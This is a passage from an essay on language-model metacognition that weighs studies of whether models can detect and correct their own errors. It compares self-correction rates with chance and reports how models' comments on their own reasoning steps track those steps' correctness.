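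The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but 97 of the 120 failures the researchers categorised led to another failure of the same kind. Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that the models mostly improved by chance. A rough calculation supports them. If every rejected question had had another 23% chance of success, the share would have risen to $0.23 + 0.77 \times 0.23$, or about 41%.

In the version of the task where the models had to invent questions, the share of valid ones rose from 17% to 28%, slightly below the 31% expected from a second attempt alone. When they could find and adapt existing trick questions, it rose from 29% to about 60%, compared with an expected 49%, so some of that gain may reflect real correction. Three language-model judges decided which questions had failed, so the experiment mainly tests whether a model can use such a verdict to repair its work. It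 provides little evidence about whether the models could find their own failures.

*First Try Matters* (2025) found a similar weakness within chains of thought. Once a reasoning model had proposed an answer, its later steps mostly confirmed it and seldom overturned it. This shows weak control only if the answer was wrong. If 90% of first answers were correct, a perfect checker would confirm 90% of them. How often models reject wrong first answers is therefore a better measure of control.

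The weakness may also lie more in what models usually do than in what they can do. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) describes most reflection after an answer as shallow self-monitoring that rarely leads to substantial revision. But when the researchers prompted richer reflection, the models corrected 69.3% of the cases in which self-correction had previously failed. Because the prompt came from outside, the models had not controlled their work by themselves, but their architecture did not prevent the correction.

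Other evidence suggests that written reflections carry information. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) compared three reasoning models' comments about their own steps with the quality of those steps, using questions from competition mathematics and a difficult science test.

| Model's comment on the step | Steps that were correct |
|---|---|
| Positive | 78.1% |
| Uncertain | 66.2% |
| Negative | 45.6% |

The comments were far from reliable, since nearly half of the steps that the models criticised were correct. They still tracked quality, which suggests that phrases such as "but I am not sure" are not mere filler. This is evidence of monitoring, but it does not show whether the comments changed what the models did next.

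The negative position therefore rests mainly on weak control. In *Metacognitive Closure and Consciousness in Large Language Models*, Yoshizawa and Mogi (2026) report a milder conclusion from earlier work on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model: its metacognition depended on the conditions and was less robust than people's. The negative position is too strong as a claim about every model and task, because the CountDown model's own check normally determined when it stopped searching. It is more plausible as a claim about how the 2025 models handled open-ended work, where they had no stated target for deciding when to stop.
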